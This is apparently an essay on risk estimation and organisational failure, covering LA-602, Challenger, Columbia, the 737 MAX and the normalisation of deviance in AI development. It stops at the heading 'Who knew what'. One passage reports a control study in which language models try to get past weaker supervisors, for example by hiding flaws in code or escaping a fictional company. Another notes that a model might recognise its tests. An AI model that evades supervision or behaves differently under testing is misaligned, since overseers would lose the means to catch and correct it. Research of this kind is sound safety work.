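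In 1946, LA-602 set an upper limit by assuming the worst wherever the physicists were unsure. The Bravo designers instead estimated the most likely yield, which was sensible for design but a poor basis for deciding how far away people needed to be. If they had also calculated the yield with every lithium-7 nucleus reacting, they would probably have got a far higher figure. However, assuming the worst works only for reactions that somebody has thought to include, and LA-602 closed with a caveat about reactions that nobody had thought of.

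### Allowing for a flawed safety argument

Ord and colleagues propose a way to take such mistakes into account. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they are really giving the probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the chance that the experts are right multiplied by the risk if they are, and the second is the chance that they are wrong multiplied by the risk in that case.

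Suppose a report's estimate of the probability of catastrophe is one in a billion. The argument behind it looks very solid, so we give it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, we think the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. The probability that the argument is sound and a catastrophe happens is then about one in a billion, and the probability that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

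Almost all of the total comes from the second term, so refining the original calculation barely changes the total. If the experts used the same argument to lower their figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

For most risk estimates, doubt about the argument could just as well lower the figure as raise it. But a claimed probability of one in a billion is already so close to zero that doubt can only change it noticeably by raising it.

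A more serious objection is that the last two inputs are guesses. Ord and colleagues admit that accurate values are very unlikely to be available, and that we have "very little idea" what the risk of a disaster at a particle collider would be if the safety argument failed. They have several answers to the objection.

Error rates in other fields give a rough minimum for the chance that the experts' estimate is flawed. A statistical study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Physicists are probably more careful, but it would be surprising if they were thousands of times more careful.

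Their collider example is more relevant. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists estimated the chance that it would create a form of matter able to consume the earth at less than two in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, far higher than the estimated risk. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. It relied on planets and stars having survived natural collisions, but nobody would be around to ask the question on a planet that had not survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so the physicists' conclusion was apparently right despite the flaw.

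Another answer is to work backwards from the risk one would accept. Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, and a disaster would kill the 6.5 billion people then alive. The chance that the safety argument is flawed and disaster follows must therefore stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. Anyone can ask the people who want to proceed why they think it is that low, even without knowing the true value. Ord and colleagues thought those people would need a substantive argument, which in effect gives them the burden of proof.

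Independent arguments also help, because all of them would have to fail for the conclusion to be wrong. A 2008 analysis of the CERN collider argued that tiny black holes would evaporate, that if they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge that made them harmless, and that if both claims were false, dense stars would already have disappeared.

Ord and colleagues apply the point to their own method. If there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report should be taken at face value, the estimate is 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million. This comes to about one in 10 million, still a hundred times the report's one in a billion.

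These answers deal better with the chance of a flaw than with the risk if there is one. If we put that risk at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total is about two in a billion, only double the report's figure. A low value seems reasonable for atmospheric ignition, because a bomb was so far from heating enough air that an error in LA-602 would not by itself mean that nitrogen could burn. The thousandfold increase therefore illustrates how large the correction can be, but its actual size depends on what else is known about the danger.

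### The missing calculation for AI

AI developers have nothing like LA-602. They have no accepted theory for deciding which quantity to exaggerate, or how large a margin would be enough. Engels and colleagues write that experts do not agree on the probability that a superintelligent AI would escape human control. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, has put the probability high enough to make loss of control the default outcome. Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, considers it negligible. Amodei put it at 10% to 20% in 2023.

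These estimates do not all measure the same thing. Amodei's higher estimate, which Yudkowsky and Soares cite, covers more than loss of control, for example. But different definitions alone cannot explain why the estimates range from nearly zero to more likely than not. The experts have great technical skill and much the same evidence, so some of them must be badly wrong. Skill in nuclear physics soon led Bethe and Teller to agree about the danger they were assessing, but skill at building AI has not led these experts to agree about its danger.

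Rough estimates are still worth using. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, argues that risk managers often have only imprecise, contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement, and have to use them when a choice is unavoidable. It adds that the probabilities claimed for AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a good reason to take the danger seriously. It is much harder to use such estimates to show that a system is safe enough. A guess of 10% still calls for caution if the true figure could be 1% or 50%, but a guess of one in a million offers no reassurance if the true figure could be 1%.

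The formula's inputs are also different for an AI company, which might claim a less extreme level of safety than the collider studies did and support it with a much weaker argument. For example, a laboratory might put the risk from a new model at one in a thousand because the model behaved well in testing. If that argument has a one-in-five chance of being flawed, since the model might have recognised the tests, and the risk is 10% if it is flawed, the total risk is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 2.1%. These inputs are invented, but with them a seemingly small doubt about the tests raises the estimated risk about twentyfold.

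Other dangerous industries have to meet numerical limits. Engels and colleagues cite American standards of fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for aircraft, and less than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of core damage for nuclear reactors. A reactor that only just met that standard would have to run for about a thousand years to reach a 10% chance of core damage, which is a much smaller disaster than the ones Amodei has in mind.

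#### Tegmark's Compton constant

In 2025 Tegmark, by then a prominent campaigner on AI risk, proposed that AI companies do their own version of the wartime calculation. He and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including Engels, defined the "Compton constant" as the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI. A Guardian report preserved in News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* quotes him as saying that the companies building such systems need to calculate it. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he added, a remark also quoted in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He hoped that if several companies agreed on a method and published their results, the numbers would create political pressure for common safety rules.

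The paper behind the proposal studies one plan for keeping control, in which weaker, trusted AI systems supervise stronger ones. The researchers had language models play four games in which one side tries to get past a supervisor, for instance by hiding a flaw in a program or escaping from a fictional AI company. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess and extrapolated to a gap of 400 points, at which the weaker of two chess players would score about one point in eleven on average. The estimated chance of successful supervision ranged from 9.4% in the escape game to 51.7% in a debate game. In the debate game, a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

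PC Gamer reports that Tegmark's own calculations gave a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity. That is close to the failure rate in the worst of the games, but the games don't measure the real danger, because the models were playing roles the researchers had given them in settings the paper calls simplified. Nobody yet knows how to calculate the Compton constant, and the paper presents its method as a first step towards an estimate, to be repeated under more realistic conditions.

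The paper does usefully show how such a risk would add up over generations of AI. If each new generation brings the same independent chance of permanently losing control, the chance of keeping control shrinks every time. At 1% per generation, it falls to 50% after about 69 generations. At 10%, it falls to 50% after between six and seven. A company could therefore judge the risk of each release acceptable even when the total risk from the series is unacceptable.

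Even if experts shared a calculation, they could still disagree about how much risk is too much. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. AI might offer far more than five minutes, so the acceptable risk could be higher, but most of the people who would bear it have not been asked. Amodei's lowest 2023 figure is more than 30,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton, although Amodei's figure covers AI as a whole and Compton's covered a single test. If Buck quoted him correctly, Compton had also decided what level of risk would make him stop before he saw the result of the calculation.

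## How warning signs come to look normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Unlike the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, who apparently had no sign of their mistake until the bomb went off, NASA had seen signs of trouble for more than eight years. Engineers had measured damage to the part that later failed and had written increasingly worried memos about it, but NASA kept flying the shuttle.

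The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened and called the process the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept repeated departures from a safety standard because no disaster has followed. The people she studied ran tests and followed procedures, and each decision looked sensible when they made it.

### The damage to the seals

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), often called the Rogers Commission, traced the loss of the shuttle to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built each booster from steel segments and sealed the joints between them with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings.

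The first sign of trouble came in a 1977 test, before the shuttle had flown. Thiokol had calculated that pressure would close the joint, but it opened, which meant that the backup ring might lose contact with the metal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers doubted that the opening would cause significant problems. In 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that they could not count on the backup, and they reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA then waived its rule requiring a backup, less than a week before the next launch.

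By then the rings had begun to come back damaged. The Rogers Commission's history of the joint describes four flights that show how NASA and Thiokol responded.

| Flight | What engineers found | How they explained it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 1.3 mm into a ring | Holes in the putty that shielded the rings | Nobody raised it at the next flight's readiness review |
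| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Jets of gas through holes in the putty | NASA accepted erosion of up to 2.3 mm, because a ring with 2.4 mm missing had sealed in a laboratory |
| January 1985 | Soot had passed the first ring, and heat had reached a backup ring | The "worst case temperature change in Florida history" | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A ring in a nozzle joint had lost 4.3 mm and never sealed, and its backup had eroded too | A leak test at too low a pressure had missed a bad seal | NASA raised the test pressure and kept flying |

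Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) describes a cycle that fits each of these flights. Engineers first treat an anomaly as an increase in risk. They then attribute it to something peculiar to that flight, such as a hole in the putty or a freak cold spell, calculate that the joint can tolerate the damage, and recommend flying. The accepted damage becomes the new baseline, so similar damage on a later flight no longer counts as a surprise.

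The engineers had started with a design in which no gas should reach the rings, but by 1985 reviewers mostly asked whether the latest damage was within past experience. After the April 1985 flight, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a formal "launch constraint", and then waived it for six flights in a row. He told the Commission that a constraint meant checking whether the latest observations were within NASA's "experience base". In December a Thiokol manager, Brian Russell, wrote to the company's project director, Allan McDonald, asking for the problem to be closed, although a Thiokol team was still working on a fix. Russell later told the Commission that he did this because he had been asked to. Four days after Russell's letter, McDonald asked NASA to close the problem.

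Vaughan explains why able engineers missed the trend. The shuttle was a new kind of vehicle, designed for reuse, and they expected every flight to come back with some damage. A damaged flight was often followed by a clean one, which suggested they had fixed the problem. Later the damage became so frequent that it looked like normal operation. She thinks the changes could have shaken the belief that the risk was acceptable if they had all come at once.

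One of the remedies also made the damage worse. NASA raised the air pressure in its leak tests to make sure that putty was not hiding a faulty ring, but the air blew holes in the putty, and hot gas later came through them. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% after one increase and to 88% after another. Russell and Mulloy both said they had known of the problem. Accepting more erosion to get a reliable leak test was reasonable if the erosion was harmless, but nobody understood the joint well enough to know that it was.

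### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, the forecast temperature for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol had estimated that the rings were at 53°F (12°C) on the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985. Cold rubber is stiffer, and Thiokol's engineers feared the rings would not move quickly enough to follow the joint as it opened. In bench tests the previous year, a ring at 100°F had stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes. In a launch, the ring had to seal within a fraction of a second.

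Thirty-four people at three sites discussed the problem by telephone. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers most worried about the rings, could not quantify his concern. Someone pointed out that soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F.

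Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw they were not getting through. A senior vice-president, Jerald Mason, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When Thiokol's managers rejoined the call, they recommended launching.

Several participants later recognised that the burden of proof had shifted. Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that reviews normally required people to show that a flight was safe, but this time the engineers had to prove it was not. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," Lund testified, adding that he should have noticed the change and did not. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that the demand was unreasonable. If the engineers had claimed to prove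 that every cold joint would fail, they would have been wrong, because the other five joints of that type held.

#### The comparison nobody made

The engineers had better evidence than they realised. In discussing temperature, the participants looked only at flights with damaged rings, and those flights were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. The pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. (These counts evidently cover only the joints between booster segments, since the nozzle joints suffered on many warm flights too.)

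If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because all four came after NASA had raised the leak-test pressure for these joints to its highest level. Six of the 15 flights after that change had damage, including all four cold ones, which would happen by luck about 1 time in 90. That is still strong enough evidence to justify waiting for a warmer day. Vaughan notes that two investigators working for the Commission, neither of them an engineer, eventually did the comparison.

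The air was 36°F when Challenger lifted off, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The Commission put the joint temperature at 31°F, 22 degrees below the previous low.

### Mistake or calculated risk

Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that she had been looking for a case of organisational misconduct and, after reading the Commission's report, at first thought she had found one. It seemed that "amoral, calculating managers" at NASA had weighed the schedule against the astronauts' lives and chosen the schedule.

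There was plenty of evidence for that view. The shuttle programme needed income from launching commercial satellites, so delays cost money. The Commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its advice "to accommodate a major customer". *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, summarises the Commission's finding as being that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. That phrase combines two different accusations, that managers knowingly risked other people's lives or that they discounted a danger they should have recognised.

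After reviewing an archive including more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents, Vaughan concluded that the launch was a mistake, not misconduct. She argues that the actions the Commission treated as rule violations followed NASA's rules. The two accounts seem to conflict directly on at least one point, because the Commission cites a requirement to report launch constraints to a higher level of management, and Marshall had not reported them. But a manager could break a reporting rule without expecting the shuttle to explode.

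Her best evidence concerns the engineers who opposed the launch. She reports that all but one left the teleconference expecting more damage to the boosters but no catastrophe. They had little reason to invent this, since claiming to have foreseen the explosion would have made them look better. If even these engineers did not expect to lose the shuttle, it is hard to believe that the people arguing for the launch did. A purely calculating manager would also have had a strong reason to wait, because losing a shuttle would set the schedule back far more than a day's delay.

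Vaughan accepts that some organisations do calculate in this way. At Ford, documents showed executives comparing the cost of redesigning the Pinto, which had already killed people, with the monetary value they put on the lives they expected to be lost. But she cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found that only two involved carefully weighing costs and benefits.

Challenger therefore looks mostly like a case of people discounting a danger. Thiokol's managers come closest to knowingly gambling, since their own engineers had just explained the risk to them face to face. Production pressure mattered either way. Vaughan thinks it worked mainly by shaping what people considered a reasonable decision, before they consciously weighed anything. That makes it harder to correct than greed, because the threat of punishment does little to deter people who don't believe they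 are taking a risk.

### What 24 successes could show

Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. If management were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman thought the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets was a better guide. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 4%. He thought a mature design might fail once in 50 flights, and that with special care the rate might fall below 1 in 100, but he doubted that 1 in 1,000 was attainable.

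Challenger's last launch was the 25th shuttle flight, and Mulloy had cited the previous 24 as a reason not to change the rules. If each flight had carried a 4% risk of destroying the shuttle, or one loss in 25 launches on average, NASA would still have had about a 37.5% chance (0.96^24) of 24 successes in a row.

By the usual 95% standard, 24 successful flights rule out only risks above roughly 12% per flight. If the risk of loss per flight is p, the chance of 24 successes is (1 − p)^24, which falls to 5% when p is about 11.7%. To rule out risks above 1 in 100,000 by the same standard, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

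The record also did little to show whether the engineers or the managers were right. A run of 24 successes had a 79% chance at the engineers' risk of 1 in 100 and was almost certain at the managers' 1 in 100,000. The record was therefore only about 1.27 times as likely under the managers' figure, so someone who first thought the two figures equally likely should have then given the managers' figure a 56% chance of being right.

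These calculations assume that every flight carries the same risk. That assumption favoured NASA, because no earlier flight had been nearly as cold. The calculations also count each earlier flight as a success, though many had come back with evidence that the joint was not working as designed. Feynman compared relying on past flights to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort before the next.

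Feynman was especially critical of a claim that the rings had a "safety factor of three". Erosion had gone a third of the way through the ring's radius, and in a test the ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. He compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. Such a bridge would not have a safety factor of three, because its beams were not supposed to crack at all.

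### Columbia

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint, moved or retired the managers responsible, began recording every anomaly so that engineers could look for trends, and included astronauts in launch decisions. On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing another crew of seven. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing, making a hole that let in hot gas on re-entry.

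The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that August that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights for which it had pictures. NASA's original design requirements allowed for neither foam loss nor hot gas reaching the O-rings, but over the years it had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damaged area, and managers either cancelled the requests or did not pursue them. Without the pictures, the engineers had little chance of proving that there was a danger, yet the board found that they were once more having to do so.

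Vaughan, in *System Effects* (2005), recalls a press conference a few days after the Columbia accident. The shuttle programme manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam about the size of the one that had hit the wing, and doubted that foam could have caused the loss of the shuttle. "We were comfortable with it," he said.

An organisation can study its own failure in great detail and then repeat it. Vaughan thinks NASA did this partly because the Rogers Commission had put most of the blame on individual managers and poor communication. NASA replaced the managers and changed the procedures, but the budget and schedule pressures remained. Its new safety office lacked the direct authority over safety work that the Commission had recommended, and the safety staff at each NASA centre still got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. White House and Congressional budget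 decisions later undid some of the improvements. Vaughan says it is impossible to know how much NASA also forgot.

Vaughan worked on the Columbia board's staff, and the board used her earlier research when it compared the two accidents. The board's agreement with her therefore does not independently confirm her theory, though the long history of foam strikes does not depend on that theory.

NASA did learn from the joint's failure, and the redesigned joint never caused another loss. Vaughan reports that NASA always stopped flying to fix a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. But it handled ambiguous problems badly when the shuttle kept surviving them. The complete flight record also supports the risk estimates of the engineers whom Feynman interviewed. NASA launched shuttles 135 times and lost two, or about one in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the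 chance of losing two would have been about one in a million.

### Why work drifts towards danger

Vaughan's account is about one agency, but Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, proposed a more general model in 1997. He pictured an organisation's work as a point moving within three boundaries. The organisation runs out of money if the point crosses the first, staff have more work than they can manage if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third. Managers who cut costs push the point away from the financial boundary, and staff who look for easier ways to do their jobs push it away from the workload boundary. Both pushes tend to move it towards the accident boundary, although nobody intends this.

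People notice quickly when costs or workloads are too high. The accident boundary is much harder to see, because well-designed systems have backups, so one failure usually does no harm. In April 1985 the shuttle's first ring failed completely, but the backup ring held and the shuttle landed normally. Rasmussen thought organisations should try to make the boundary visible to the people working near it, instead of relying on campaigns that tell everyone to be careful.

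Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, calls this gradual movement "drift into failure" and stresses that each small adaptation makes the next one easier to justify. Both ideas help explain why sensible people might end up in a dangerous position. But Rasmussen's boundaries have no units, and his model doesn't predict when an organisation will cross one.

A more basic objection is that drift is easy to see only afterwards. Once we know that the O-rings failed, the memos about them stand out from everything else on the engineers' desks. But many of the shuttle's 60 million parts had problems, and most of those problems never hurt anyone. Any organisation that relaxes a standard will seem to have been drifting if it then has an accident. If it doesn't, people may say, sometimes correctly, that it learned the old standard was too strict.

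An example in Feynman's appendix both supports the objection and partly answers it. NASA originally certified a running time for the shuttle's main engines only if two sample engines had each run twice that long without failure. When some turbine blades cracked, NASA set the limit for those blades at the shortest running time after which it had found cracks, without halving it. It also stopped counting a cracked blade as a failure and counted only a completely broken one, so by its definition no engine had ever failed.

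NASA had loosened its standards for the shuttle's main engines in much the same way as for the boosters, yet the engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. Feynman accepted that the cracks in the engines' turbine blades might grow slowly enough to be safe. But he didn't need an engine failure to see that the standards had slipped. He compared the rule before the cracks appeared with the rule afterwards, and asked whether NASA had learned anything about the blades that justified the change. People inside an organisation could ask the same question before an accident, provided that somebody has kept a record of the old rule.

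### Whether AI developers are drifting

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the companies building AI are prone to the same process. They compare Challenger with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and take four mechanisms from the research on such failures:

1. *Production pressure* makes safety work unwelcome, and not only because of the delay: research into a model's internals may reveal something that makes it harder to sell.
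2. *False assurance from prior success* leads people to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. When a company releases a model and nothing goes badly wrong, it gains confidence in both the model and its tests, and takes that confidence into the next, more capable generation.
3. *Structural secrecy* is Vaughan's term for the way division of labour and reporting lines keep safety information from decision-makers without anyone hiding it.
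4. *Erosion of independent oversight* happens when regulators come to rely on the organisations they regulate. AI companies largely write, run and enforce their own safety tests, much as Boeing did much of its own certification work.

False assurance seems the most useful mechanism for understanding AI, because the same arithmetic applies: several uneventful releases are weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. They are even weaker evidence if each new model can do things that earlier ones could not. Releasing a model with capabilities well beyond those of earlier models is more like launching a shuttle at 31°F than like making a 25th launch in ordinary weather.

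The case for the other mechanisms is less direct. Barkett and colleagues write that the burden of proof in AI has already shifted as it did at NASA. They cite a mathematical model of AI races, a 2014 book and two papers on competition and cooperation among developers, none of which describes an actual launch decision inside a laboratory. They also say that production pressure reversed NASA's burden of proof over a period of years. NASA's standards did loosen gradually, but Boisjoly and Lund both remembered the reversal itself as new that evening. "Erosion" is also an odd word for oversight of AI, because there was never much of it to erode, and Barkett and colleagues themselves call it embryonic.

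Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions they describe are consistent with normalisation, "but consistency is not proof". When safety researchers resign or a company rewrites its safety policy, standards may be slipping, or the organisation may be adapting sensibly to what it has learned. Barkett and colleagues suggest using the history of policy revisions to tell the two apart, but they have not yet done so. They chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases cannot show how often this kind of drift ends in disaster.

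AI is also harder to inspect than a booster. Engineers could measure how much of a ring had burned away, but it is often unclear whether a model's strange behaviour is a warning or just how the model works. Barkett and colleagues think this makes the problem worse, since people cannot correct faults they don't see. It also makes their theory harder to test, because there may be no agreed standard for measuring a departure. Before testing a model, a laboratory could reduce this difficulty by writing down which results would stop the release.

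They also acknowledge that AI developers know much more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. The loss of Columbia in 2003 is a reason not to rely too much on that knowledge, because by then NASA knew more than almost any other organisation about how the Challenger disaster had happened.

#### How much competition had to do with it

In *Organizational Risks*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) present Challenger as a catastrophe that happened when competitive pressure was low, since the space race with the Soviet Union had largely faded by 1986. This seems to contradict Barkett and colleagues, who put production pressure first among their four mechanisms.

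The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues also blame a culture that had come to put the pace of launches ahead of safety, which is a form of production pressure. Organisations can face such pressure even without a rival. NASA had promised Congress that the shuttle would largely pay for itself, which required many flights a year.

NASA was no longer racing the Soviet Union, but Thiokol still had competitors, so Hendrycks and colleagues go too far when they describe an "absence of competitive pressure". In July 1985 Boisjoly warned his managers that unless they solved the O-ring problem in time, a flight might fail or NASA might give the contract to a competitor. Competition was therefore also a reason for Thiokol to fix the joint. On the night before the launch, however, Thiokol's dependence on NASA gave its managers a reason to tell NASA what it wanted to hear.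 An agreement among AI developers to slow down could remove pressure from rivals, but each laboratory would still face pressure from investors, customers and release dates.

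## When staff know of a danger and the organisation does not act

The argument that a capable organisation would stop in time assumes that its decision-makers know what its staff know. On the night before the Challenger launch, the worried engineers at least spoke to the managers who were deciding. In many organisations, the person who has seen a problem never meets the person who could stop the work. Even if both do their jobs well, the organisation may carry on as if nobody had noticed the problem.

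### How knowledge gets lost when nobody hides it

Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" to describe how an organisation's structure can hide a danger without anyone covering it up. Large organisations divide their work because nobody can do all of it, so each specialist sees one part and can't easily judge the others. Reports also get shorter as they move up. A researcher's 40 pages might become one page for the head of department and a green box on a slide for the chief executive. Each person has a good reason to shorten the report, because the next reader has less time, but they usually cut the caveats first.

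The sociologist Barry Turner studied the public inquiries into three disasters in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976). He found that institutions held rigid beliefs, "decoy" problems drew attention away from the real one, and officials neglected complaints from outsiders. One of the three was Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. Three years earlier, a local council engineer had written to the National Coal Board about the danger of tipping slurry behind the school.

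Turner called such cases failures of foresight. *Barry Turner*, a 2023 review of his work, describes how he thought they develop. An organisation starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and precautions to match. During a long "incubation" period, events that contradict those beliefs build up unnoticed. Two departments may each hold half of the evidence. Someone may file a warning as a maintenance complaint, or a senior colleague may overrule the person who raised it. An accident then makes the connection between these events obvious, and the inquiry clarifies what had been a confusing problem.

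Toft (1992), in *The Failure of Hindsight*, also writes that people have often known the cause of a disaster beforehand and done little or nothing about it. *Organizational disasters* finds that difficulties with information kept organisations from acting on warnings in cases as different as the collapse of Barings Bank and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. But these studies start from disasters, and there is usually no public inquiry when a manager hears of a fault and fixes it, so the studies can't show how often organisations do act on warnings.

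### Why good reviewers can reach a bad decision together

Able people can make up for each other's mistakes if they don't all make the same ones. Suppose nine reviewers vote on whether a new AI model is safe to release, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, so the group makes only a tenth as many mistakes as one reviewer. If they all make the same errors, perhaps because they all rely on one flawed test, the majority is right only 80% of the time, which is no better than one reviewer, but their agreement gives people more confidence in the result.

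Real groups fall between full independence and a single shared judgement. If the reviewers share one judgement in a quarter of cases and judge independently in the rest, the majority is right 0.75 × 98% + 0.25 × 80%, or about 93.5% of the time. That is still good, but the error rate has more than tripled, from 2% to about 6.5%. *Disaster equals energy plus misinformation* (Howd, 2018) quotes Turner's warning about organisations that coordinate by getting decision-makers to agree that "they will all neglect the same kind of consideration". A laboratory in effect does this when it gives every reviewer the same summary.

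Voting can also go wrong when the reviewers do think independently. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied a problem known as the discursive dilemma. Suppose a release is unsafe if the model is dangerous and its safeguards are weak, and safe otherwise. Three reviewers disagree:

| | Is the model dangerous? | Are the safeguards weak? | Is the release unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
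| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the reviewers think the model is dangerous and most think the safeguards are weak, yet they vote two to one that the release is safe. The group's answers are inconsistent even though each reviewer's own answers are consistent. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no rule for combining votes can guarantee consistent answers if it counts every reviewer equally and settles each question in the same way, using only the votes on that question.

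It therefore matters whether reviewers vote on the release itself or separately on the two reasons for stopping it. Suppose the model is dangerous and its safeguards are weak, and each of three reviewers has an independent 80% chance of being right about each. A single vote on the release would stop it about 70% of the time, while separate votes on the two reasons would stop it about 80% of the time. Separate votes would also cause slightly more false alarms: if the model were dangerous but the safeguards strong, they would wrongly block it about 9% of the time, compared with 7% for a single vote. That seems a good trade when the harm is irreversible, but a laboratory that records only "approved, two to one" will never learn that it could have voted on the reasons separately.

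### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had been building airliners for decades when two of its new 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. They are plainly angry with both Boeing and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but much of their evidence comes from the two organisations' own emails and test records.

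#### New engines on an old design

In December 2010 Boeing's European rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, promising up to 15% better fuel efficiency from its new engines. The following month the head of Boeing's airliner business told staff that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, and that Boeing should probably build a new small aircraft instead. In the spring, American Airlines, which had bought only Boeings for more than a decade, told Boeing it was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. By August Boeing had decided to put new engines on the 737. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

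The new engines were larger and sat differently on the wing, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. It pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, without a command from the pilots.

As first designed, MCAS operated only at high speed, in conditions that airliners rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing let MCAS operate at low speed too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It could also activate repeatedly. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one.

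Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a US Air Force refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick.

Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training, so a requirement could have cost Boeing up to nearly $400 million. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In the end, most MAX pilots did not know MCAS existed.

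#### Who knew what

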